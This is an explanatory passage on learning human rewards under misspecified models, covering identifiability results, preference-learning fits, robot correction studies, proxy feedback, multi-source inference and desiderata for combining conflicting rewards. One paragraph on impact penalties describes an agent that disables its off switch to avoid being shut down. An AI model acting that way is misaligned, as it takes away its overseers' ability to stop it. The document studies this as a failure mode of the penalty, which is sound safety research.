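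These are worst-case results, so a single contrived reward is enough to break a guarantee. Few people want a robot to gain 900 for entering a cell and lose 1,000 for leaving it, and a learner that favours simple rewards might never select such a reward. Skalse and Abate accept that some guarantees could hold if the set of candidate rewards were restricted. For instance, if only one move in the environment carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. But someone would then have to know that the true reward belongs to the restricted set.

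Hong and Bhatia's more hopeful result, that the error in the reward grows at most linearly with the error in the model, also depends on its assumptions. They measured the error numerically and assumed that a single reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that numerical distance is a poor guide to whether a reward is safe to optimise, and that in most real problems many rewards fit equally well. The two papers therefore do not contradict each other. A designer relying on Hong and Bhatia's result has to argue that her problem meets its conditions.

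### Learning the model along with the reward

If every fixed model is wrong somewhere, a program might try to learn people's biases and preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot determine both. They model a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner that captures the person's biases and turns R into a policy. They assume the learner knows the policy perfectly and ask which pairs satisfy p(R) = policy.

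Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy, because the planner could ignore the reward. So whatever the learner does, its regret will be at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function it cannot rule out.

Machine learning usually deals with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the preference doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Anyone who has the pair can compute the policy with a few more lines of code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that limit:

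- The planner always produces the observed policy and the reward is zero everywhere. The person wants nothing.
- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does. The person is perfectly rational.
- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does. The person gets everything wrong.

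A sensible pair (p, R) also has a mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite of R and reliably fails to get it. The mirror image takes only two extra minus signs to write down, so a preference for simpler explanations cannot distinguish what people want from its opposite.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, and that in some language the right answer has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such languages exist, but a person would have to know the right answer to design one. They also show that the problem remains when running time is counted as well as length.

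A weaker part of the argument is the conjecture that sensible pairs are much more complex than the absurd ones, though the mirror-image argument doesn't need it. The evidence for the conjecture is that human biases are full of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, across cultures and even with their own earlier answers, about what counts as irrational.

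Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, so they must share assumptions they did not get from observation. A program could use some of the same "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

They illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely hand would beat her, but Bob is betting as if he holds it. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have taken his confidence as proof that he will win. The call fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. If you could see that Alice's decision procedure estimates her chances from the cards and not from Bob's manner, you would conclude that she wants the money, but you would still be assuming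 that the parts of the procedure mean what they appear to mean.

The Boltzmann-rational result suggests that even a weak assumption about behaviour can be useful. If people take the best action more often than any other, a learner can recover their optimal policies without knowing the pattern of their mistakes. This assumption rules out a person who gets everything wrong, but it is false wherever a bias leads people to choose a wrong action most often. A program can also start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit what people do. Skalse (2025, doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) credits Shah and colleagues with pioneering the learning of behavioural models from data in 2019, but doubts that any such model will be free of error.

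### What comparisons recover when the model is false

Developers of language models usually learn rewards from comparisons, which also requires an assumption about how people choose. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score and applies the choice formula of Jeon and colleagues to the scores, with two options and β = 1. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* what training with this model produces when no set of scores matches people's real choices.

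Training provably brings the model's choice probabilities as close as possible, on average, to the real ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Each pair of answers counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so the learned scores depend on which comparisons were collected as well as on what people prefer.

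Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80 percent of the time. If the three pairs appear equally often, the closest fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. If A and B appear together twice as often as the other pairs, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last, and predicts that A beats B 62 percent of the time. Doubling the comparisons of B and C instead would put B first, even though people's preferences are the same in every case.

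Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on 16 artificial items. They altered a set of choice probabilities so that no scores could match them, but kept the same closest fit. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the learned scores relative to that fit fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model was true, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points with the altered probabilities, because even the closest-fitting scores could not reproduce them.

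The paper also offers a way to judge whether the model suits a dataset. The model fits exactly if, for each prompt, independent processes produce the preferred and rejected answers. If someone makes the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, the processes are not independent and the model may well be wrong. Pukdee and colleagues admit that independence is hard to test in data as complex as text.

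Even when the model is correct, learning the true reward depends on having the right comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general instructions from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82 percent of the test pairs correctly. Models trained on two safety-focused datasets ranked 74 and 75 percent correctly, although they separated good answers from bad almost as widely. The safety comparisons were less informative about the differences that mattered in the test. Another reward model determined the correct ranking of each test pair, so these figures measure agreement with a proxy.

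### Noticing that no candidate fits

All the learners described so far pick the candidate reward that best explains the evidence, without checking whether it explains the evidence well. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, built a robot that does check. A robot arm carries a cup over a table, and a person pushes the arm away because it is too close to her. The robot has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people, and the push happens to lower the arm a little. An ordinary learner infers that she wants the cup closer to the table.

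The robot avoids this mistake by checking how efficient the push was. It calculates the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, then estimates

β = k / (2 × (effort of the actual push − effort of the gentlest push)),

where effort is the squared size of the push and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, which is 7 for an arm with seven joints. If she pushes straight down with an effort of 1.5 when 1 would have been enough, β is 7. If she pushes mostly sideways with an effort of 10, β is about 0.4, and she probably meant something that the robot doesn't know about.

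From β, the robot works out the probability w that the correction concerned a feature it knows. It then updates its weights, which here measure cost:

new weights = old weights − α × w × (features after the push − features before),

where α sets the speed of learning. With w = 1 this is the ordinary update, and with w = 0 the robot learns nothing from the push.

Bobu and colleagues first recorded 12 people pushing the arm to correct its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. They then replayed each push to versions of the robot that represented different features. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot represented the feature that the person meant to correct. When it didn't, β was close to zero, but the push still changed the represented features enough to mislead a learner that treated every correction as reliable.

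They then had 12 new participants correct the arm while it learned, with and without the new method. The methods performed equally well in the two tasks where the robot knew the relevant feature. In the two where it didn't, the new method led to significantly lower regret, measured by how far the features of the robot's path were from those of the desired path. Participants also reported less unintended learning, though they saw no difference in how well the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. The study was small, and ten of the 12 participants had technical backgrounds.

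This method needs its own normative assumption, which is that people push efficiently when they correct something the robot knows about. The robot would mistake a clumsy push for an irrelevant one and learn too little from it. Bobu and colleagues reduced this risk by fitting the relationship between β and w to recorded pushes whose purpose they knew, but a designer may not have such recordings for a new task.

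The method also doesn't learn the missing feature. A follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), describes a person who pushes the robot's arm to keep a coffee mug upright. The robot's only feature is distance from the table. An ordinary learner's weight for that distance swings back and forth with each push. The cautious learner's weight changes much less, but the robot still doesn't learn to keep the mug upright.

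## Adding cheap proxy feedback to scarce expert feedback

Bobu's robot largely ignores a correction it cannot explain, but ignoring imperfect evidence is wasteful when good evidence is expensive. A company that trains a language model to answer medical questions might collect a few hundred judgments from doctors and many thousands from medical students. Whether the students' judgments help the model learn what the doctors would prefer depends on the kinds of mistakes the students make.

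Simply pooling the proxy and expert feedback works badly. Suppose that, for patients who wake with headaches, students prefer painkillers to a blood test in 80 percent of 1,000 comparisons, while doctors prefer the blood test in 90 percent of 20 comparisons. A model that matches the pooled data will predict a preference for painkillers 79 percent of the time, and more student data would move that figure closer to the students' 80 percent.

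Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, set out conditions under which cheap proxy data provably help. They treat proxy feedback as having one part that moves the model towards the true policy and another that moves it away. For example, raters may recognise a helpful answer but also prefer longer ones. Common remedies, such as keeping the model close to its starting point, limit both parts. A learner can do better with a few expert judgments if the proxy has the right structure.

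### What the students must get right

A policy gives a probability distribution over answers y for each prompt x. E is the policy that the doctors' preferences lead to, and S is the policy that the students' preferences lead to. Each has the form π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/b), where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward behind that group's comparisons, and b sets how close the trained model must stay to π₀. The 2024 version of the paper by Zhu and colleagues gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient.

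| Condition | In symbols | In the medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Same grouping | E(·\|x₁) = E(·\|x₂) exactly when S(·\|x₁) = S(·\|x₂) | Students treat two patients alike exactly when doctors do |
| Coverage | E(X) ⊆ S(X), where X is the set of all prompts | Any advice doctors give, students give to somebody |
| Few dimensions | S(X) ⊆ φ(V), where V is a bounded region of D-dimensional space with flat sides and D + 1 corners | D numbers are enough to describe any advice |
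| Smooth correction | d(E(·\|x₁), E(·\|x₂)) ≤ L·d(S(·\|x₁), S(·\|x₂)) | If students advise two patients almost alike, so do doctors |

In the table, d is the distance between two answer distributions, L is a constant, and φ is a one-to-one map that stretches or shrinks distances by no more than fixed factors.

None of the conditions requires the students to be right. Consider two groups of students, with invented medical advice:

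| Complaint | Doctors | Student group A | Student group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache on waking | Blood test | Painkillers | Painkillers |
| Headache after work | Painkillers | Rest | Painkillers |
| Sore legs after a run | Rest | Blood test | Rest |

Group A gets every case wrong but meets the conditions. The learner only has to replace painkillers with a blood test, rest with painkillers, and a blood test with rest. It can learn these three substitutions from a handful of doctors' judgments, however many ways patients describe their symptoms. Group B gets two out of three cases right but fails the conditions because it gives the same advice for both kinds of headache, so no substitution can turn its advice into the doctors'. Another method might still learn something from group B, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

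Zhu and colleagues think it reasonable to expect medical students to group symptoms as doctors do, because basic training teaches this. They would not expect it of crowd workers with no medical background, or expect smooth corrections from raters who may be adversarial. A developer can therefore use the conditions to decide whom to recruit. The conditions are harder to check afterwards, because they refer to the expert policy, which is still being learned.

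Zhu and colleagues dropped the separate condition on grouping in the version they presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. The inequality for smooth correction already ensures that doctors treat two patients alike whenever students do. Students may now draw distinctions that doctors consider irrelevant.

### Learning in two stages

The procedure splits the model into an encoder, which turns a prompt into a point in a D-dimensional space, and a decoder, which turns that point into a distribution over answers. (The paper also puts a linear map between them.)

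1. Train the encoder and decoder on the students' comparisons. The training method, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without fitting a separate reward model.
2. Freeze both parts, insert a small adapter between them, and train only the adapter on the doctors' comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, under the conditions, some adapter turns the students' policy into exactly the doctors' policy. The doctors' data then have to determine only a function from D dimensions to D dimensions. Let ε be the permitted gap between the model's loss on the training comparisons and its loss on new ones. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, the number of doctors' comparisons that is enough grows as

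(D/ε²)·(c√D/ε)^D,

where c is larger when the correction is less smooth. Without the students' data, a similar formula applies with D′ in place of D, where D′ is the number of dimensions in a general-purpose numerical summary of the prompts and may be far larger. If D is 1 and D′ is 10, halving ε multiplies the requirement by about 8 with the students' data and by about 4,000 without it.

The result assumes that the first stage recovers the encoder and decoder perfectly, which is a fair approximation only if student data are very plentiful. Both formulas give amounts of data that are sufficient but may not be necessary, so they do not prove that a learner without student data needs that much.

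In 2025 the researchers added a small artificial case that meets the conditions. Each prompt consists of five numbers, there are three possible answers, and D is 1. The proxy's log probabilities are the expert's divided by 5, so where the expert's odds for one answer over another are 32 to 1, the proxy's are 2 to 1. The case is easy because the proxy already ranks the answers correctly, and the adapter only has to correct the proxy's confidence.

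### Sources with different gaps

Students and doctors in this example have different rewards in mind. Combining two sources of feedback can also be worthwhile when both reflect the same true reward, because each leaves part of that reward undetermined.

Skalse and colleagues call data source f no more ambiguous than source g if any two rewards that produce the same data under f also produce the same data under g. Two sources are incomparable if this holds in neither direction. The researchers prove that combining two incomparable sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than either leaves alone. A change to the reward leaves the combined data the same only if it alters neither source's data, so the combination is never more ambiguous than either source. Because the sources are incomparable, some changes also alter the first source's data but not the second's, and others do the reverse.

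In the rug grid with a discount factor of 0.9, for example, one source of feedback is noisy comparisons of whole routes from the starting cell, with β known to be 1. The other is error-free comparisons of fragments, including single moves.

| Change to the reward | Noisy comparisons of whole routes | Error-free comparisons of fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Add 9 for entering the top middle cell, subtract 10 for leaving it | No effect | Entering that cell now beats entering the top left cell; before, they tied |
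| Double every reward | The person picks the detour over the crossing 96 percent of the time instead of 83 | No effect |

With both sources, the learner can detect either change.

The practical gain may be modest because, as Skalse and colleagues note, most common sources seem to have similar gaps in any one environment. If the first source is no more ambiguous than the second, the second adds nothing with unlimited data, though it may still help when data are scarce. The theorem also assumes that the learner models both sources correctly.

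### One reward from four kinds of evidence

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) presents a learner that infers a single reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, where a stop means a supervisor halts the robot. The learner uses a separate likelihood for each kind of feedback. The examples below use the original rug robot with β = 1 and no discounting.

| Evidence | Probability under reward R | Example |
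|---|---|---|
| Route A preferred to route B | The choice formula of Jeon and colleagues, with two options | Detour preferred to crossing: 95% |
| Demonstration | Product over its steps of exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,b)), summed over actions b | First step goes up: 49% |
| Rating k for route A | F(c_k − R(A)) − F(c_{k−1} − R(A)) | Detour rated neutral, between cutpoints 3 and 6: 61% |
| Stop at step t | h(t) × the product of 1 − h(u) over earlier steps u | Stop as the robot steps onto the rug: 78% |

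F is the logistic function, F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and the cutpoints c mark where one grade ends and the next begins. The chance of a stop depends on accumulated mistakes:

h(t) = 1 − exp(−λ·Σ ρ^(t−u)·Δ(u)), summed over steps u up to t.

Here Δ(u) is the return lost by the action at step u compared with the best action, λ measures how strict the supervisor is, and ρ sets how quickly she forgets. In the example, stepping onto the rug loses 3 and λ is 0.5. With ρ = 0.1, the value in the paper's simulations, a supervisor who lets the robot onto the rug has only a 14 percent chance of stopping it at the next step.

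If the kinds of evidence are independent once the reward is known, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by all the likelihoods. Computing it exactly is impractical except in small problems. Baur and colleagues instead train one neural network that outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action, and a second that estimates Q. Training maximises the sum of the expected log likelihoods, with one penalty for deviating from a standard normal prior and another for rewards that are inconsistent with the estimates of Q.

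Baur and colleagues count it as an advantage over earlier methods that nobody has to weight demonstrations against comparisons by hand, but the likelihoods still contain such weights. A larger β for demonstrations makes each demonstration count for more, so the designer's assumptions about people's reliability determine how much influence each source has.

They tested the method with simulated feedback on three gridworlds and three standard control tasks. In the gridworlds, the learner received 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. They trained a policy on each learned reward and scored it by the true reward, with 0 for random behaviour and 100 for a policy trained on the true reward. Because a learner with all four kinds of evidence had more data in total, they also tested every learner with the same number of items, 64 in most tasks and 256 in LunarLander.

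| Task | Best single type | All four types | Best single type, equal total | Best pair, equal total | All four, equal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Sparse grid | 95.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Trap grid | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.7 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
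| LunarLander | 115.7 | 93.5 | 115.7 | 101.4 | 112.4 |

Adding more kinds of evidence clearly helped in the grids, but much of the gain came from having more evidence overall. When the total was held at 64 items, using only comparisons worked better than splitting the items across four types in two of the three grids. Demonstrations and ratings were the best pair in the cliff and sparse grids. Grid scores varied a lot between runs, with standard errors of around 12 points in some cases. In LunarLander, demonstrations alone did best in both tests.

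Joint inference did much better than learning a separate reward from each source and averaging them. Averaging scored 54.9 in the cliff grid and 47.3 in the trap grid. Separately learned rewards can differ in scale and shaping, so their average may not be meaningful.

A learner could score high without having found the true reward. Baur and colleagues also measured the distance between the learned and true rewards in the grids, which, like STARC distance, is 0 when the rewards are equivalent. With all four types and the full data, the distance was still between 0.38 and 0.52.

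### Confidence in a wrong likelihood

Joint inference relies on every likelihood being right. Baur and colleagues tested this by changing how the simulated people behaved while keeping the learner's likelihoods the same. People making comparisons had a β of 0.01, which made their choices nearly random, while the learner's likelihood used 5. Demonstrators had a β of 0.1, and the learner's likelihood used 10. Ratings contained extra noise, and supervisors stopped the robot much less readily than the learner's likelihood predicted.

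| Evidence with a wrong likelihood | Cliff grid | Sparse grid | Trap grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Comparisons | 90.3 | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stops | 100.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Demonstrations | 38.1 | 50.0 | 73.0 |
| All four | 43.2 | 50.0 | 53.8 |

The other evidence made up for bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for bad demonstrations. In the cliff grid, one nearly random demonstration outweighed hundreds of sound judgments, probably because the learner counts each step of a demonstration as a separate choice and, with an assumed β of 10, treats each choice as strong evidence.

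These experiments measured return, not the learner's confidence. A calculation with the rug shows how proxy feedback can outweigh expert feedback. Suppose the rug weight is either −5 or −1, equally likely at first, and the learner assumes that everyone chooses with β = 1. Five experts all prefer the detour, which gives odds of about 560 to 1 in favour of −5. Ten hurried raters, who care only about speed, then choose the crossing six times and the detour four times. Their answers alone give odds of about 85,000 to 1 in favour of −1. Multiplying the likelihoods leaves the learner more than 99 percent sure of −1, although every expert preferred the detour. The raters' six crossings would not look suspicious, since a weight of −1 predicts about seven in ten.

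Baur and colleagues suggest that a learner could infer parameters such as β instead of fixing them. In this example, that would help at first. If the learner fits β to the raters' answers under each candidate weight, it treats the raters as barely better than chance, and the odds return to about 450 to 1 in favour of −5. But with 1,000 hurried comparisons in the same proportions, the odds become about a million to 1 in favour of −1. Estimating β accounts for carelessness but not for these raters' consistent preference for speed, so more of their answers strengthen the wrong conclusion.

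## Four desiderata for combining two conflicting reward functions

When the hurried raters outweighed the experts in the rug example, the learner became almost certain of the wrong weight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ask what a learner should believe in such a case. Their learner receives two reward functions that other programs have inferred and must combine them into one posterior. In Alice's case, one program infers from her words that she wants avocado toast, and another infers from her past choices that she wants cake. She may have mentioned toast only to impress her friends, or she may mean to eat better and choose cake in moments of weakness. Either way, at least one program is confidently wrong, so the learner's posterior should be broader.

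Some earlier work added the two rewards together. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) does this with a reward that a designer specified and one that a program inferred from how people had left their surroundings. The sum is a single reward function, so it does not show that the two rewards conflicted.

### Why multiplying likelihoods fails

Write u and v for the weights in the two inputs and θ for a candidate set of true weights. Suppose Alice's choices give u = (3, 0), meaning 3 for cake and 0 for toast, and her words give v = (0, 3). The learner has no prior opinion, and assumes that each input equals the true weights plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Multiplying the likelihoods gives

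P(θ | u, v) ∝ exp(−|θ − u|²/2) · exp(−|θ − v|²/2) = exp(−|θ − m|²) · exp(−|u − v|²/4),

where m is the midpoint, (1.5, 1.5). The factor containing m is a bell curve with variance 1/2, half of what either input would give alone. The last factor measures the conflict. It is 1 when the inputs agree and about 0.011 here, but it is the same for every θ, so it disappears when the learner normalises.

The learner has therefore become more certain of something that neither input supports. Both inputs have a gap of 3 between the two foods, but a gap that large has a posterior probability below 0.3 percent. Two inputs of (1.5, 1.5) would have produced the same posterior. The designer could widen the posterior by assuming noisier inputs, but it would then be just as wide when the inputs agreed.

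When the only inputs are two conflicting reward functions, there is no other evidence to show which is wrong. With more sources, good evidence can make up for bad, as it usually did when Baur and colleagues multiplied four likelihoods.

### What the posterior is for

Krasheninnikov and colleagues derive their desiderata from how an agent uses the posterior. The agent has to earn reward now, ask questions about the true reward, and preserve option value. The planners that could balance all three were slow and worked only where option value did not matter, so the researchers consider asking questions and preserving options separately.

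A posterior should be broad where the evidence is poor and narrow elsewhere, because an agent that starts from a confident mistake wastes its first questions. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that learned from ten demonstrations. The demonstrator neglected one or two features, such as the distance between a cup of coffee and a person. The standard method keeps everything it inferred from the demonstrations. Their method identifies the neglected features and discards what it inferred about them, keeps what it inferred about the well-taught features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Averaged over 20 configurations, it scored 13 percent higher than the standard method after five questions and 11 percent higher after ten. But when it mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discarded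 good information and started out worse than the standard method.

### Preserving option value

To preserve option value, Krasheninnikov and colleagues adapt attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*. The original method penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other rewards, compared with doing nothing. Those rewards can be random. Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead draw them from the posterior, and count only losses:

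Impact(s, a) = E_r[max(Q_r(s, ∅) − Q_r(s, a), 0)].

Here ∅ means doing nothing, and Q_r(s, a) is the best return available under reward r after action a. The agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) − λ·Impact(s, a), where Q is based on the expected reward and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose Alice sends a robot to a café with enough money for one item. She wants either cake or toast, with equal probability. The right item is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9 and λ = 1, the robot's options are:

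| Where the robot is | Action | Q | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the counter | Walk on | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| One step from the counter | Wait | 4.05 | 0 | 4.05 |
| At the counter | Buy either item | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| At the counter | Wait | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

The robot walks to the counter and waits. Once Alice answers, only one candidate reward remains, so buying the right item has no impact and the robot buys it.

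This works because the penalty applies only when the robot picks its next action. In the original method, the penalty is part of the reward, so it counts against any plan that ends in a purchase. Buying would then be worth 5 − 4.5λ, and with λ below about 1.1, the robot would buy something as soon as it arrived. With a higher λ, the value of buying would be negative, and the robot would have no reason to set out. No value of λ would make it walk to the counter and wait. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want an agent that starts on such a plan but pauses just before the step that destroys an option.

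Waiting makes sense only if an answer is likely to come. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) study an agent that learns the true reward at a random later time. They prove that the agent's best policy until then balances the average reward against the return it could expect once it knows the true reward. In the café, the robot should wait if Alice has more than an 11 percent chance of answering at each step, and otherwise buy something. The action-by-action rule ignores this chance, so a robot following it would wait forever.

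Penalising only losses also has a drawback. Suppose an agent will be shut down if it does nothing. Disabling the off switch then improves its prospects under every reward, so a penalty on losses does not deter it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), the source of the losses-only rule, found this when it compared the agent's situation with what would have happened had the agent never acted. Penalties on losses let the agent disable the switch, while penalties on any change did not. But penalising every change can prevent useful ones. Walking to the counter raises the robot's attainable return under either reward from 8.1 to 9. With λ = 1, a penalty on that change would stop the robot one step short.

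*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists further limits of the original method. The agent has to compute Q for every auxiliary reward, the designer has to set λ by trial and error, and the method doesn't guarantee any limit on how often the agent will do harm. The adapted version also needs a Q for each reward it draws and a value for λ.

### Support on feature-by-feature mixes

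The first two desiderata aim to keep the true reward among the candidates. One plausible kind of error corrupts a few weights in each input, independently. Where the inputs then differ, one of them is probably right, but it may be a different one for each feature. The set of possible mixes is

M = {θ : θᵢ = uᵢ or θᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i},

and Desideratum 1 requires the support of the posterior to include all of M. For Alice, M contains the two inputs, (3, 3) and (0, 0), so the learner must allow that she likes both foods or neither.

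If each input reward function has a 10 percent chance of getting any given weight wrong, and two wrong weights never have the same value, then when the two inputs differ on a weight, one of them is right about 95 percent of the time. If they differ on ten features, there are 1,024 ways to mix their weights, and there is about a 58 percent chance that one of these mixes has all ten weights right. The protection weakens as the number of conflicting features grows.

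Being in the support only requires a probability above zero. A Gaussian is positive everywhere, so the posterior above meets this requirement even though it assigns both inputs very low probability. In explaining the desideratum, Krasheninnikov and colleagues ask for "significant probability" on the mixes, which is what an agent needs in practice.

### Support on intermediate tradeoffs

The inputs may also misweight one feature relative to another. Krasheninnikov and colleagues define the tradeoff point between features i and j as Tᵢⱼ = θᵢ/θⱼ. Desideratum 2 requires the distribution over rewards to have support on all the tradeoff points between those of u and v.

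In the paper's example, an assistant has to book one of four flights for Alice. She said she wants the shortest, which gives weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her earlier bookings favoured cheap flights, which gives weights of −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The table shows the return of each flight under these two pairs of weights and two intermediate pairs.

| Weights (cost, hours) | $1, 9 hours | $2, 5 hours | $6, 2 hours | $9, 1 hour | Choice |
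|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −9) | −82 | −47 | −24 | −18 | $9 flight |
| (−3, −7) | −66 | −41 | −32 | −34 | $6 flight |
| (−5, −5) | −50 | −35 | −40 | −50 | $2 flight |
| (−9, −1) | −18 | −23 | −56 | −82 | $1 flight |

The feature-by-feature mixes do not cover all of these choices. Besides the inputs, M contains (−1, −1) and (−9, −9). Under both, an hour is worth $1 and the $2 flight is best. The $6 flight is best only if an hour is worth between $1.33 and $3, so an assistant that considered only M would never choose it.

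Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider this desideratum especially important for asking questions. If the assistant assumed that one of the inputs must be right, it would ask Alice to choose between the $1 flight and the $9 flight. If she values an hour at $1, she likes those two equally, and the assistant has left out the flight she would prefer to both. An assistant that considers every tradeoff can ask whether she would pay $4 more to save three hours, and her answer rules out two of the four flights.

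A question can also be too narrow to settle a tradeoff. Merker and colleagues tried telling people which neglected feature to focus on when answering. In simulations with one neglected feature, results improved quickly and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others.

### Informativeness about desirable behaviour

A posterior that is too broad can stop a cautious agent from acting at all, so the posterior also has to reflect where u and v agree. Desideratum 3 is that if u and v lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the posterior should lead to it too. It has three formal versions. F(θ) denotes the feature expectations of an agent that optimises θ, and Fᵢ(θ) denotes the expected total of feature i.

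| Version | If this holds | Then every θ in the support must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Fᵢ(u) = Fᵢ(v) for some feature i | Fᵢ(θ) = Fᵢ(u) for that feature |
| Medium | F(u) = F(v) | F(θ) = F(u) |
| Weak | All the mixes in M, including u and v, have the same feature expectations | F(θ) = F(u) |

The strong version implies the medium one, which implies the weak one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find the strong version especially useful because it applies when inputs agree on only part of a task, and they expect complete agreement to be rare.

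But the strong version can rule out compromises. Suppose the $2 and $6 flights each have a stop and the other two are nonstop. Both inputs then lead to a nonstop flight, though neither gives stops any weight. The strong version requires every reward in the posterior to lead to a nonstop flight too, which excludes the intermediate tradeoffs that lead to the $2 and $6 flights. The medium version does not require this, because the two inputs lead to flights with different prices and durations.

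The medium version can conflict with support on the mixes. Suppose one input gives the rug robot −5 for the rug and −1 per cell, while the other gives −15 and −5. Both give 10 for the goal and send the robot around the rug. A mix of −5 for the rug and −5 per cell sends it straight across, for a return of −10 instead of the −15 it would get by going around. Desideratum 1 requires the support to include this mix, but the medium version forbids it. The weak version allows it, because the mixes disagree about the route. In one of the paper's cooking tests, the strong version and support on the mixes similarly require opposite behaviour from the same inputs.

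Part of the conflict over the rug comes from a difference in scale. If we divide all the weights in the second input by 5, it still produces the same behaviour, but every mix now leads to a path around the rug. A designer should therefore put the inputs on a common scale before mixing them.

The formal versions are also stricter than the idea behind them, which was only that *most* rewards in the support should lead to the shared behaviour, not all of them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest developing a softer version for active learning, which works better when no reward has a probability of exactly zero.

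### Balance between the two behaviours

In the café, with λ = 1, the robot waits as long as neither food has a probability above 90 percent. If the posterior gave toast 95 percent because of some quirk in how the learner combined the inputs, the robot would buy toast without asking. Desideratum 4 guards against this by requiring the behaviours of the two inputs to be about equally common among rewards drawn from the posterior:

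P(F(θ) = F(u)) ≈ P(F(θ) = F(v)).

The assistant has to balance its belief between behaviours, because spreading it evenly over weights can make some behaviours more likely than others. If it spreads its belief evenly along the line of weights from (−1, −9) to (−9, −1), it gives the $9 flight a probability of 19 percent and the $1 flight 12.5 percent. Doubling the weights inferred from Alice's bookings would not change which flight is best under them, but it would change the probabilities to 10 percent for the $9 flight and 22 percent for the $1 flight.

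This desideratum suits a learner with no reason to trust one input more than the other. If Alice's words had proved more reliable than her habits, a designer would want the posterior to favour her words.

### Using the reward in a new environment

If the agent will work only in the environment where it learned the rewards, the posterior needs to cover only the behaviours that the mixes produce there and the tradeoffs that affect what the agent does. For these four flights, one reward per flight would be enough.

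Rewards that lead to the same behavior in one environment can lead to different behavior in another, as happened in the move from the slippery grid to the dry one. In the flight example, valuing an hour at either $5 or $9 leads to the $9 flight. On another route, with a five-hour flight for $2 and a four-hour flight for $9, saving the hour costs $7, so the two values lead to different bookings. The posterior therefore has to contain the true reward, or at least one that leads to the same behavior in the new environment. It is more likely to do so if it covers the full range of mixes and tradeoffs.

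### When both inputs are wrong in the same way

Informativeness is dangerous when the inputs agree on something bad. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a household robot that learns from both inputs to wash dishes with soap, so it never needs to ask about it. But suppose soap would ruin one of Alice's pans. Under the strong version, every reward in the support leads to using soap on that pan. The robot won't ask, and it can't learn to avoid soap even if Alice objects, because rewards that avoid it have a prior probability of zero, which Bayes' rule cannot raise.

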